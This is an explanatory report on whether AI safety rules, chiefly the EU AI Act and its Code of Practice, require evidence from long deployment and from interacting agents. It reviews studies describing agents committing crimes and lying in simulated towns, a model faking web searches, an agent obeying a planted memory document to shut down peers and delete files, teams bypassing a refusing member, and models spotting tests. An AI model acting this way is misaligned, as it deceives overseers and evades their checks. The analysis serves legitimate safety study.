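# How AI rules leave out safety evidence from long deployment and from interacting systems

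## What it means for a rule to require safety evidence

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release. Since 2023, those companies, several governments and the European Union have issued policies, codes and statutes describing what a developer should show about a model's safety. Critics often complain that these rules cover one model at a time, around its launch, and that no developer has to show how its model behaves over months of use or when interacting with other companies' models. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what counts as safety evidence and as requiring it.

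Safety evidence means test results, measurements or records that someone offers to support a claim that an AI system is acceptably safe. A test score proves little by itself. If a model does badly on an exam about growing pathogens, someone still has to explain why that means the model could not help a person make a weapon.

### Safety cases

Engineers call a written explanation of that kind a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Its four parts are objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In the paper's worked sketch, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence is evaluation reports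 and the findings of outside testers. The scope covers who can use the model, with what safeguards, and how much the model may improve before the developer has to write a new case. The developer writes the document, someone else reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides, treating the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them.

The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aerospace firms, car makers and others followed. These industries keep the document up to date from early design until the operator scraps the system. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize AI researchers for borrowing the name but dropping much of this practice. They argue that AI safety cases mostly go no further than "safe to deploy". They compare this with aviation, where aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions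 throughout development, not merely because the test planes stayed in the air.

The criticism is slightly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who mention continual updating and whose sketch has a built-in expiry. But the sketch expires only when the model's abilities grow, through further training or better tools, and not when users discover an unexpected problem.

### Three kinds of evidence

A release test is an evaluation of a model, or a changed version of it, before it becomes available. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives a typical example in its survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Before releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the model helped novices with work relevant to biological weapons.

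Deployment-time evidence is evidence about how a model behaves over weeks or months of real use, gathered to test a safety claim. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) collected such evidence at OpenAI for *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took old ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same graders to real conversations. One misbehaviour they tracked was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the rate in real use was 35.2.

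Multi-agent evidence describes how AI systems behave when they interact. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams of agents on 12 business tasks. The teams met the business goals better but followed the rules of conduct less closely.

These categories overlap. A developer can test a team of agents before release, or watch agents interact for months afterwards, so a rule could require multi-agent evidence at either point.

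Some experiments on AI teams do not test cross-developer interaction, in which systems built on different companies' models interact and no single company controls them all. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), for instance, covers only Anthropic's Claude models. One company can retrain or switch off every member of such a team. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) contrasts this with agents that interact across organisational boundaries, where failures can occur that no single organisation's controls can reach. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives trading agents as a present-day example, since they serve owners with different interests and today's models are not trained to deal strategically with competing or hostile agents.

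### How far a clean test record goes

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is ε, the chance of N clean tests in a row is (1 − ε)^N. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean record cannot rule out at 95% confidence:

(1 − ε)^3,000 = 0.05, so ε ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000.

Statisticians use a shortcut, the rule of three: after N trials without a failure, the upper bound is roughly 3/N.

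At a failure rate of one in 1,000, 10 million sessions would produce about 10,000 failures. That is an upper limit, and the real number could be zero, but 3,000 clean tests are too few to distinguish a harmless model from one that fails thousands of times. To lower that limit to one expected failure in 10 million sessions, the developer would need about 30 million clean tests.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that takes many actions for one user. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent with an upper bound on failures of 0.5% per action. At that rate, 1,000 unattended actions would produce 5 failures on average, with a 99.3% chance of at least one. If a person reviewed the agent's actions during the trial and stopped the bad ones, the clean record is evidence about the reviewer rather than the agent.

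The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and that real use resembles them. Three thousand rewordings of a hundred scenarios are not 3,000 independent tests. Test sets can mislead about real use in two ways, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, and users may ask for different things than the testers did.

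Scale is the easier problem to address. Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to draw out a bad answer, even if it did not do so on the first try, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a rule for stopping tests once the chance that the next session reveals a new kind of failure falls below a chosen limit. Both methods assume that tests come from the same distribution as real use. Li and colleagues can correct for a known difference, but nobody knows at launch how people will be using the system six months later.

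Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026. For the median type of misbehaviour, the rate changed more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. The comparison is rough because OpenAI was also changing system prompts and other settings during that time, but it suggests that a rate measured in launch week can become outdated.

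Another weakness of conventional tests is that a model may recognize them as tests and behave differently than it would in real use. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

Better release tests could still close much of the gap for common misbehaviour. Most of the 21-fold error in predicting calculator hacking came from differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers can fix. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Better tests would help less with rare catastrophes, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has slightly less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

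Interaction between developers' models creates a different counting problem. Ten developers with one model each make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs and 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 triples. Running 3,000 tests on each of these 165 groups would take 495,000 tests and establish only the 1-in-1,000 ceiling for each group. When one developer releases a new version, 9 pairs and 36 triples need testing again. These counts leave out differences in roles, tools and numbers of copies. If it matters which model is the buyer and which is the seller, the 45 pairs become 90.

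*Emergence World* (2026) proposes testing models in representative mixtures, which would require far fewer tests than covering every combination. Someone would then have to decide which mixture is representative, and a developer that sees only its own traffic would lack much of the information needed to do so.

### Five questions for every regime

An evidence demand is a rule or commitment that says who must produce which safety evidence, when, about what, and what follows if the evidence is missing or bad. Five questions bring out how much a given demand amounts to:

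1. What triggers the duty?
2. What unit does the assessment cover: a model, a product, or a group of systems?
3. What evidence must someone produce?
4. Who checks it?
5. What happens if it is missing or bad?

If a rule requires safety evidence only for a new release, it requires no new evidence for a model that stays in service for a year without an update, however much the model's use changes. A calendar date or a serious incident can trigger the requirement instead.

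*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds little guidance on where to draw the boundary of an assessment when one company's model sits inside another company's product. A provider develops the model and puts it on the market. A deployer, such as a bank, connects it to customer accounts and perhaps to a supplier's agent. An assessment of the model alone leaves out the accounts and the supplier's agent.

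The kind of evidence also varies. Ziosi and colleagues find that many company policies focus on capabilities (what a model can do), with some attention to propensity (what it tends to do) and less to the setting in which people use it. They add that most current assessments are of isolated models.

"External" checking can mean several things too. In some audits called external, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and may have been able to veto publication of bad results.

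METR surveyed twelve frontier safety frameworks, the policies developers publish to explain how they assess and limit severe risks. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine set conditions for halting a planned deployment.

### Mention, information duty and condition

A rule can address a subject in three ways, from weakest to strongest. It can only mention the subject, as the EU Code of Practice does when it names interactions between AI systems as a possible source of risk. It can create an information duty, which requires someone to collect or report facts about the subject. Or it can set a condition, which makes release or continued use depend on what the evidence shows.

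The United Nations rules for driverless cars, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026, combine a condition with an information duty. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must meet the condition of demonstrating, through a safety case, that their system poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor and report on the cars in service, an information duty that UN News (2026) explains as a way to assess performance on real roads. Reporting becomes a condition only where bad figures oblige somebody to act, for instance by restricting the cars or withdrawing an approval.

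OpenAI's framework, in the version METR quotes, prohibits deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold (a defined level of dangerous ability) until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. This condition on release depends on evidence about capability.

Whether a rule is legally binding is separate from how strong it is. *Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, a guide from the US drug regulator, the FDA, distinguishes studies that a company must run from those it has only agreed to run. A company's voluntary policy can set a stricter condition than a binding statute, which may require nothing more than filing reports. But the company can rewrite its own policy, and all twelve frameworks in METR's survey include provisions for revising them.

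A condition is not always more useful than an information duty. If a developer can meet the condition with 3,000 clean tests of a single model, it does not protect anyone against a failure that appears only after months or only when a second company's agent is involved. A well-designed reporting duty might at least reveal the failure.

### The claim in two halves

The claim under test is that no current regime requires evidence about long deployment or about interaction between different developers' systems. *Emergence World* makes a general version of this claim, saying that current safety certification evaluates models in isolation and uses the results to license deployment. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) is more specific about interaction. It says that tests of one model cannot assess failures such as miscoordination, conflict and collusion between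 agents, and that current risk frameworks do not anticipate some effects of agents interacting.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that the EU Code and guidance from the US standards agency NIST already call for monitoring after release, though they find the practice largely voluntary, fragmented and weakly standardised. The claim that rules leave out evidence from long deployment could therefore be false of information duties and still true of conditions. Interaction between different developers' models poses a more basic problem, because a duty on one provider concerning its own model makes nobody responsible for finding out what two providers' models do together.

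## What experiments with interacting and long-running agents have found

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that release tests of single models miss a good deal about how those models behave months later and alongside other models, so it may matter whether rules require more than these tests. Some of what the tests miss, though, would have turned up in a longer test of one model, without any other company's system.

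An experiment has to give the same model the same task alone and with others to show an effect of interaction, and it has to compare early and late behaviour in an otherwise unchanged setting to show an effect of time. Studies that make one of these comparisons well tend not to make the other, and the most ambitious study doesn't make either comparison cleanly.

### Five simulated towns

That study is *Emergence World*, which the company Emergence AI published in May 2026. The company built a simulated town with more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall, and connected it to live news and New York weather. Each agent has a role, memories that persist from day to day, and more than 120 tools for actions such as moving, talking, voting and paying. Agents use up energy constantly and "die" when it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. To earn them, agents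 present their achievements to the other agents, who vote on awarding the credits. Agents can also pass laws with 70% of the vote.

Three of the tools let agents commit crimes under the town's rules: punching another agent, stealing its credits and setting fire to a building. The prompts and tool descriptions warn that these acts are illegal, but the software allows them.

The researchers ran five versions of the town for 15 days, with ten agents in each. In four of them, every agent ran on the same model: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Roles, rules and starting resources were the same in all five towns. The researchers ran each version several times and found the broad outcomes consistent, but the published figures come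 from one representative run per town.

The crime totals in the table below come from the company's *Emergence World* web page. The survivor figures and violation rates (violations as a share of all actions) come from the paper.

| Model | Crimes in its own town | Survivors in its own town | Violation rate in its own town | Violation rate in the mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
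| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The Grok town died out after about four days of fighting. The GPT-5-mini agents hardly fought, but they neglected to do what they needed to survive and died out within a week. Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived to the end. Fortune (2026) described the Claude town as the most socially stable. The researchers do not claim to rank the models, and they chose cheap ones rather than each company's best.

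The researchers base their argument about certification on the last two columns. Claude agents committed no violations among themselves but 3 in 8,168 actions in the mixed town, while Grok agents were about ten times less likely to break the rules in the mixed town than among themselves. Since the models were the same in both settings, the researchers infer that an agent's conduct depends partly on the population around it, an effect they call normative drift. They conclude that a model certified as safe on its own may act unsafely in a mixed population.

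They also rely on mathematical work on the limits of safety training, including a result that if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour, some prompt of limited length can bring that behaviour out. This is weaker support for their conclusion, because a human can write such a prompt too. Other agents add more sources of prompts, but a model on its own has the same weakness.

### How much the mixed town proves

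All three Claude violations came from one agent, Kade, during a feud with Flora, a Gemini agent that had been setting fire to buildings for days. On day 10, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole its credits twice. The other Claude agent in the mixed town committed no violations. The threat is not on the paper's list of crimes, which covers only punches, thefts and arson.

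In the all-Claude town, the agent in Kade's role took 1,826 actions without a violation. By the rule of three, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.16%, more than twice Kade's rate in the mixed town (3 in 4,122, or 0.07%). The other nine agents in the Claude town also had clean records, so chance is not a very good explanation for the difference. Still, Kade's three violations were all retaliation in one quarrel, so they are closer to one observation than to three.

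The change in the Grok agents is much larger. At the rate from their own town, they would have committed about 105 violations in 2,277 actions, but they committed 10. Something about the mixed town probably made a difference, but it may not have been the neighbours' peaceful norms. The all-Grok town had many chains of retaliation, in which one punch led to another, so an agent with fewer Grok neighbours may have had fewer attacks to respond to. The mix of roles also differed, because the all-Grok town had ten agents in ten roles and the mixed town had three Grok agents in three of those roles.

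Agents running the same model varied a lot. In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations reported in the paper, and the third committed 3. With so few agents, a different assignment of roles might have produced quite different rates.

The experiment's setup also encourages misconduct. The prompt tells agents to favour action over talk. Agents have to maintain a set of needs, including influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidation among the ways to regain it, though it adds that physical violence is criminal. The "conflict mediator" has instructions to manufacture conflict, and the "intel specialist" has instructions to take what it can. Few businesses would give a customer-service agent such instructions, so the crime rates can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave at work.

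The crime counts for the mixed town also differ, with 352 on the web page and 237 in the paper's table. The paper suggests that crime there may have levelled off because the agents developed some restraint, while the web page notes that it levelled off when seven of them died. Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject because it develops agent software, and its web page ends with a call to build future systems on formally verified safety architectures.

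Still, the Kade episode is a fair counterexample to the idea that an agent that behaves well among copies of itself will always behave well elsewhere. Finding this behaviour may not have required a second company's model, since a tester could have put one Claude agent in a town with a simple script that kept burning down the agent's house. But with a real mixture of models, testers don't have to think of the provocation in advance.

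The study's better evidence about the effect of time concerns lying. The researchers had another model screen every logged action for deception, then checked its flags against the town's records. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception of any town, with 18 cases. In nearly all of them, an agent begging for credits said it had none when it had some. The first flag in that town came on the tenth day, so a nine-day test would have recorded neither crime nor deception. The count overstates the number of separate incidents, because one lie told to five agents counted five times, though the screening probably also missed subtler lies. Anthropic could have observed this behaviour using only its own model, by running ten copies for enough days.

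The length of a run mattered less for the more obvious failures. The violent and peaceful towns had diverged within the first week, and the researchers think early records might predict how a long run will end.

### Agents with real email accounts

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents with real tools. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a group-chat service. The agents could store memories in files and rewrite their own instructions. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks around February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make them fail.

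Most of the eleven failures and weaknesses in the paper did not require a second agent or a long memory. One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails from its owner's account. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded the whole email that contained it. Testing a single agent with a mailbox could reveal these problems in one session.

Memory mattered more in the case of an agent called Ash. A researcher who did not own Ash persuaded it to co-write a "constitution" for the chat server, and Ash saved a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" with special instructions. When Ash was reminded of the date, it checked the constitution, then tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server when the researcher asked it to enforce a list of bans in the document. The attack plants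 something in one session that takes effect in a later one, so a test that starts each conversation from scratch would miss it. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked, which would give such an attack a way to spread.

Missing memory also made Ash easier to deceive. When a researcher changed their display name to match that of Ash's owner, Ash noticed the change in the channel where they had already been talking. In a new private channel, where it had no record of its earlier suspicions, Ash accepted the false name and followed instructions to delete its own files.

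In the clearest case that needed two agents and several days to develop, a researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to reply to each other's messages. They did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text). They also designed a coordination protocol that nobody had requested, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely. Their token use was small, at under 7,000 a day, but neither agent had been told when to stop.

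Interaction sometimes made the agents safer. One agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like social engineering, and the two then worked out a safety policy together.

Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such weaknesses exist, which takes only one example, and did not estimate how often they occur. They ran no matching trials with a single agent or an empty memory. The software was also unreliable, and people prompted most of what the agents did. A more important limitation for understanding interaction between different developers' agents is that all the agents sharing a server ran on the same model. The paper describes only one case of contact beyond the lab, which was accidental. Ash posted about one of its mishaps on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and an agent from outside the lab added Ash to its list of "arrests" for stealing a password.

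### Teams compared with single agents

Shen and colleagues provide better-controlled evidence that interaction matters, because they used the same model for the single agents and the teams. They found that teams follow the rules less closely. Refusals could explain some of this gap, since single agents refuse more often and a refusal earns a perfect ethics score, but removing them for Claude Opus 4.1 only narrowed the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on a seven-point scale. Human raters who scored 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin found the same gap.

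The agents' messages also show how a team can get around a refusal. When one agent declined to work on a proposal, the others stopped emailing that agent and continued the work among themselves. A test of a single agent could not reproduce this, no matter how long it ran.

*Aligning AI Teams* suggests that results on one test may not predict results on another. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a cost limit that no program could meet together. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for a single agent's. In a second task, where the agents had to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap between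 team and single agent for the same model was only 3 points, the smallest of the five. Each setup was run about 30 times, so these differences are less likely to be due to chance than those between single runs of a simulated town.

Agents in a team kept to their own piece of the program, tested the whole program less often and were less likely to fix a problem when they found one. These behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but less of the gap in the news task. Putting one agent in charge of safety for the whole system and adding a written safety specification brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent.

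This remedy works only if someone can appoint the agent in charge. *Worse Together* (2026), which studies agents working for different users, points out that a team lead is not always available in systems that arise on their own. Agents from different companies will often meet in such systems.

Both experiments used dilemmas in which the agents had to give up some safety or some business value, so they show which one a team favors but don't measure how often teams cause harm in ordinary work. The research has close ties to Anthropic and mostly tests its models, though a company is unlikely to invent results this unflattering to its own products. The experiments establish an effect of interaction that tests of single agents miss. Because each team ran on one model, each developer could measure this effect without anyone else's cooperation. A real incident also suggests that interaction matters.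 According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately acted together in July 2026 and affected systems outside the company.

It may be possible to predict some of these effects without testing every combination of agents. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) studies a population of agents that decides whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts. The researchers add a minority of agents that always argue for dismissal, and they use records of harmless interaction from before the minority was added to forecast how far the honest agents will go along with it. If such forecasts work outside a simple task, developers could use logs they already have to predict some of these effects.

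### One model over a long conversation or task

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how safely three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B, reply when a user keeps pursuing a harmful request. A second copy of each model played the user. The two requests were about medical advice and building weapons. For each model and request, the researchers generated 2,500 conversations of up to 101 turns, including up to 51 replies from the model under test. An automatic classifier judged whether each reply was safe.

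Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe, depending on the model and request. In a separate set of shorter conversations, the share of safe replies had fallen to between 38% and 61% by turn 11 (the sixth reply). By turn 101, 15% to 44% of replies were safe.

A test that stops after the first reply would badly overstate how safe these models are under pressure. But between two-thirds and three-quarters of the decline had happened by the sixth reply, so a developer could find most of the problem before release by testing fairly short conversations, and all of it by testing longer ones. The results come from a sustained attack on small models, with only two requests and one automatic judge, and are weak evidence of what happens when an ordinary user talks to a leading model for months.

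Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied less hostile conversations in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked models questions about moral dilemmas and safety, had them debate a model from another family for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. The researchers also measured behaviour by the action each model chose in a related task, and found changes of about 40% for both.

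The debates are among the few experiments that put different companies' models in direct contact. When models only read long texts, their positions changed less (13.5% for GPT-5 and 27.2% for Grok 4, the highest of the six models in that test). Interaction may not explain the difference, because the reading tests used political questions rather than moral and safety ones. A human or a scripted opponent might also be just as persuasive as another company's model. A changed position is not necessarily less safe, since a model can also be persuaded to refuse.

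In a version where one model tried to persuade the other, stated opinions changed in the first few rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. A short test that only asks a model for its views could therefore miss much of the change in its behaviour.

Agents working on long tasks can also drift from their goals. In *Technical Report* (2025), agents traded simulated stocks while competing objectives pulled them away from their original goal. All of them drifted to some extent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could stay on course for up to 100,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested. The agents failed to sell shares that conflicted with their goal more often than they made bad trades, which suggests that a monitor that checks only for forbidden actions would miss some of the drift. Those models are now old, but *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) finds that pressure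 from accumulated context can still undermine the goals of newer ones.

*Drift No More?* (2025) compared models' replies with those of a reference model as conversations grew longer, and found that this drift did not grow without limit. If that holds generally, a moderately long test could show where a model's behaviour settles. It might still settle somewhere bad, though, and a difference from a reference model is not the same as a safety failure.

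Other failures come suddenly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a test called Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovers. The meltdowns show no clear link to the agent's context window (the text it can consider at once) filling up.

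The survey also describes how extended use can remove a safeguard entirely. When an agent's history gets too long, the software compresses it, and the compressed version can leave out safety instructions from the start of the task because they have not come up since. A release test that ends before the first compression cannot reveal this. A developer who knows this can force an early compression and check what survives, without waiting for weeks of use.

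Occasional meltdowns are harder to test for. Suppose one long run in 20 goes wrong. A developer would need 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. At 20 million tokens per run, that would take about 1.2 billion tokens for a single task. Once a product has many users with long-running agents, ordinary use may produce the same number of runs, but the developer will learn from them only if someone keeps and reviews the records.

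## What the EU rules require after a model is released

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose, including after release. A voluntary Code of Practice calls for providers to continue this work until they take a model off the market. But neither the Act nor the Code specifies how long a provider must observe a model, or which changes in the model's behaviour the provider must measure.

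### The law and the Code

The strictest duties apply to providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect against cyberattacks, according to a summary by WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's news site. The article covers risks from a model's use as well as its development, so the duties continue after release, but it sets no timetable for repeating evaluations.

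The Code supplies most of the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. The Commission states in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies that sign can show they comply with the Act by following the Code. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who drafted the safety chapter, write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that haven't signed have the same duties under Article 55 but must show compliance in another way.

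Twenty-one companies have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the Commission's list, nor are Alibaba and Moonshot, two leading Chinese developers. Some signatories probably have no model that the safety chapter covers. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters say they assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties.

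### The full assessment before release

Before putting a model on the market, signatories carry out a full risk assessment. They identify the risks, analyse each one, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Every assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other risks, such as those to public health or fundamental rights.

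To decide which risks are acceptable, a signatory sets tiers of risk in advance. It must define the tiers by the model's capabilities and may also use the model's propensities. It must leave a safety margin for later changes, such as users finding a way around a safeguard. Signatories may go ahead with a model's release or continued use only if they find the risks acceptable. If a risk stops being acceptable, the signatory has to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

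The company explains its decision in a Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, describe how the company expects people to use the model, and include the relevant test results. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, a company that has tested its model only on short tasks could write that its justification expires once users routinely leave the model working for more than eight hours. But signatories choose these conditions themselves, and the Code does not require one about duration.

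The Code also sets no minimum length for the tests. A company could submit a two-week simulation, since the Code lists simulations among the possible methods, or it could submit tests that each take 20 minutes. The AI Office would have some grounds to object to short tests, because the Code calls for evaluations whose results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test and suggests that companies document how the test environment differs from the real world. For example, a company that sells a model for week-long projects would have trouble justifying tests that all last an hour or less.

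### Lighter tests and monitoring

Under Measure 1.2 of the Code, signatories have two continuing tasks after a model is released. One is to run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points that each signatory chooses and justifies in its safety framework. The Code's examples of trigger points include the passage of time, the amount of training computation, and changes in who can use the model or what tools it has.

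If a model stays in service unchanged, a company that tests every three months will keep testing it, but a company that tests only after further training will never test it again. The Code suggests both kinds of trigger, although the second company would find it harder to justify its choice as appropriate.

The other task is post-market monitoring, which Measure 3.5 describes in more detail. Signatories must gather information about the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. (Affordances are roughly what the model's setting allows it to do, for example through tools or access to computing power.) This information is meant mainly to help them judge whether a risk might no longer be acceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update.

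The Code lists eleven monitoring methods as examples. They include collecting feedback from users, paying people who find flaws, watching public forums for signs of misuse, analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, and monitoring reasoning that the model does not show to users. Signatories must take these examples into account but need not adopt any particular one. The Code does not require them to review a minimum number of conversations or calculate a rate of misbehaviour.

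One company might read complaints and run a bounty programme, while another grades a random sample of conversations every month with its pre-release tools. Both are monitoring, but only the second could reliably notice a gradual change that users don't complain about. The "calculator hacking" that Williams and colleagues tracked at OpenAI shows how large such a sample would need to be. In a random sample of 10,000 conversations, their forecast implies an average of 0.17 cases, while the real rate implies about 3.5. At the real rate, the chance of seeing no cases would be about 3%, so this sample would probably have exposed the error in the forecast. Calculator hacking is not a systemic risk, and the Code does not oblige anyone to look for it, but companies could use the same method for behaviour that does pose a systemic risk.

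Measure 3.5 can also be read more strictly. It calls for "appropriate" monitoring, which the Code's glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The Code's measures are also meant to be interpreted in light of that aim. If a model's main danger comes from long unattended tasks, a company that only reads complaints is arguably not doing appropriate monitoring, even though collecting feedback is one of the listed methods. This reading seems closer to the text than one that lets a company pick any method it likes. But it would be hard to apply, because someone at the AI Office would have to decide case by case how much monitoring is enough, without an agreed standard.

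The duty also becomes vaguer when other companies build products on the model. A provider that offers its own chatbot or coding agent has to monitor the model in those products. The Code has no equally explicit requirement when, for example, a bank runs its own agent on the same model, though it encourages providers to cooperate with such customers and share information. The bank may hold the best records of what the model does over several months, and the provider may never see them.

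Outside researchers could fill some of this gap. Signatories have to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. In most cases, they cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator could use this access to run a model for weeks, but the Code doesn't require anyone to do this, and the free access doesn't include funding for the researchers' time. Signatories also don't have to provide this access for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process.

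### When a company has to update its report

Under Measure 7.6, signatories must update a Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification for accepting the risks. The Code gives several examples. A condition that the company listed in advance may have been met, or the model may have changed through further training or new tools. People may be using the model in materially different ways or building it into different products. There may also have been a serious incident, a near miss, or a discovery that the original tests were misleading.

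Several of these grounds for an update can arise without any change to the model, which is the strongest argument against the claim that the EU looks only at the launch. For an update, the company must repeat the full risk assessment, although it can reuse the parts that are still appropriate. If the new assessment shows an unacceptable risk, the company cannot leave the model on the market as it is.

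If the company itself changes the model, it has to finish the new assessment before it releases the changed version. When users start using the model differently, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for an update, and people can keep using the model in the meantime.

The Code also requires signatories to send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market. This would be a good time to ask for evidence from deployment, since a company will have half a year of records by then. But no update is due if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the company has identified.

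A company that relies on the first exception can easily show that it hasn't retrained a model, but to show that the model's propensities haven't changed, it would need to measure them at least twice in comparable conditions. The Code does not prescribe any such comparison. A company that monitors loosely will find fewer changes, and could then use the lack of findings as a reason to skip the report.

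The six-monthly reviews cover only the "most capable" models, which may exclude even more evidence. Leading developers often release a better model within six months, and the older one can then drop out of the reviews while thousands of businesses still use it. The models with the longest record of use are therefore the least likely to get a scheduled review, although developers must still monitor them until withdrawing them from the market, and update their reports if they find good reason.

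### Reports of serious incidents

Harm can also produce evidence after release. Under Commitment 9 of the Code, signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
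| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model or its escape | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was responsible, even without proof. It must then send further information at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The company has to describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and include any related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. If an agent's behaviour got worse over three weeks before it caused damage, a good report would show this.

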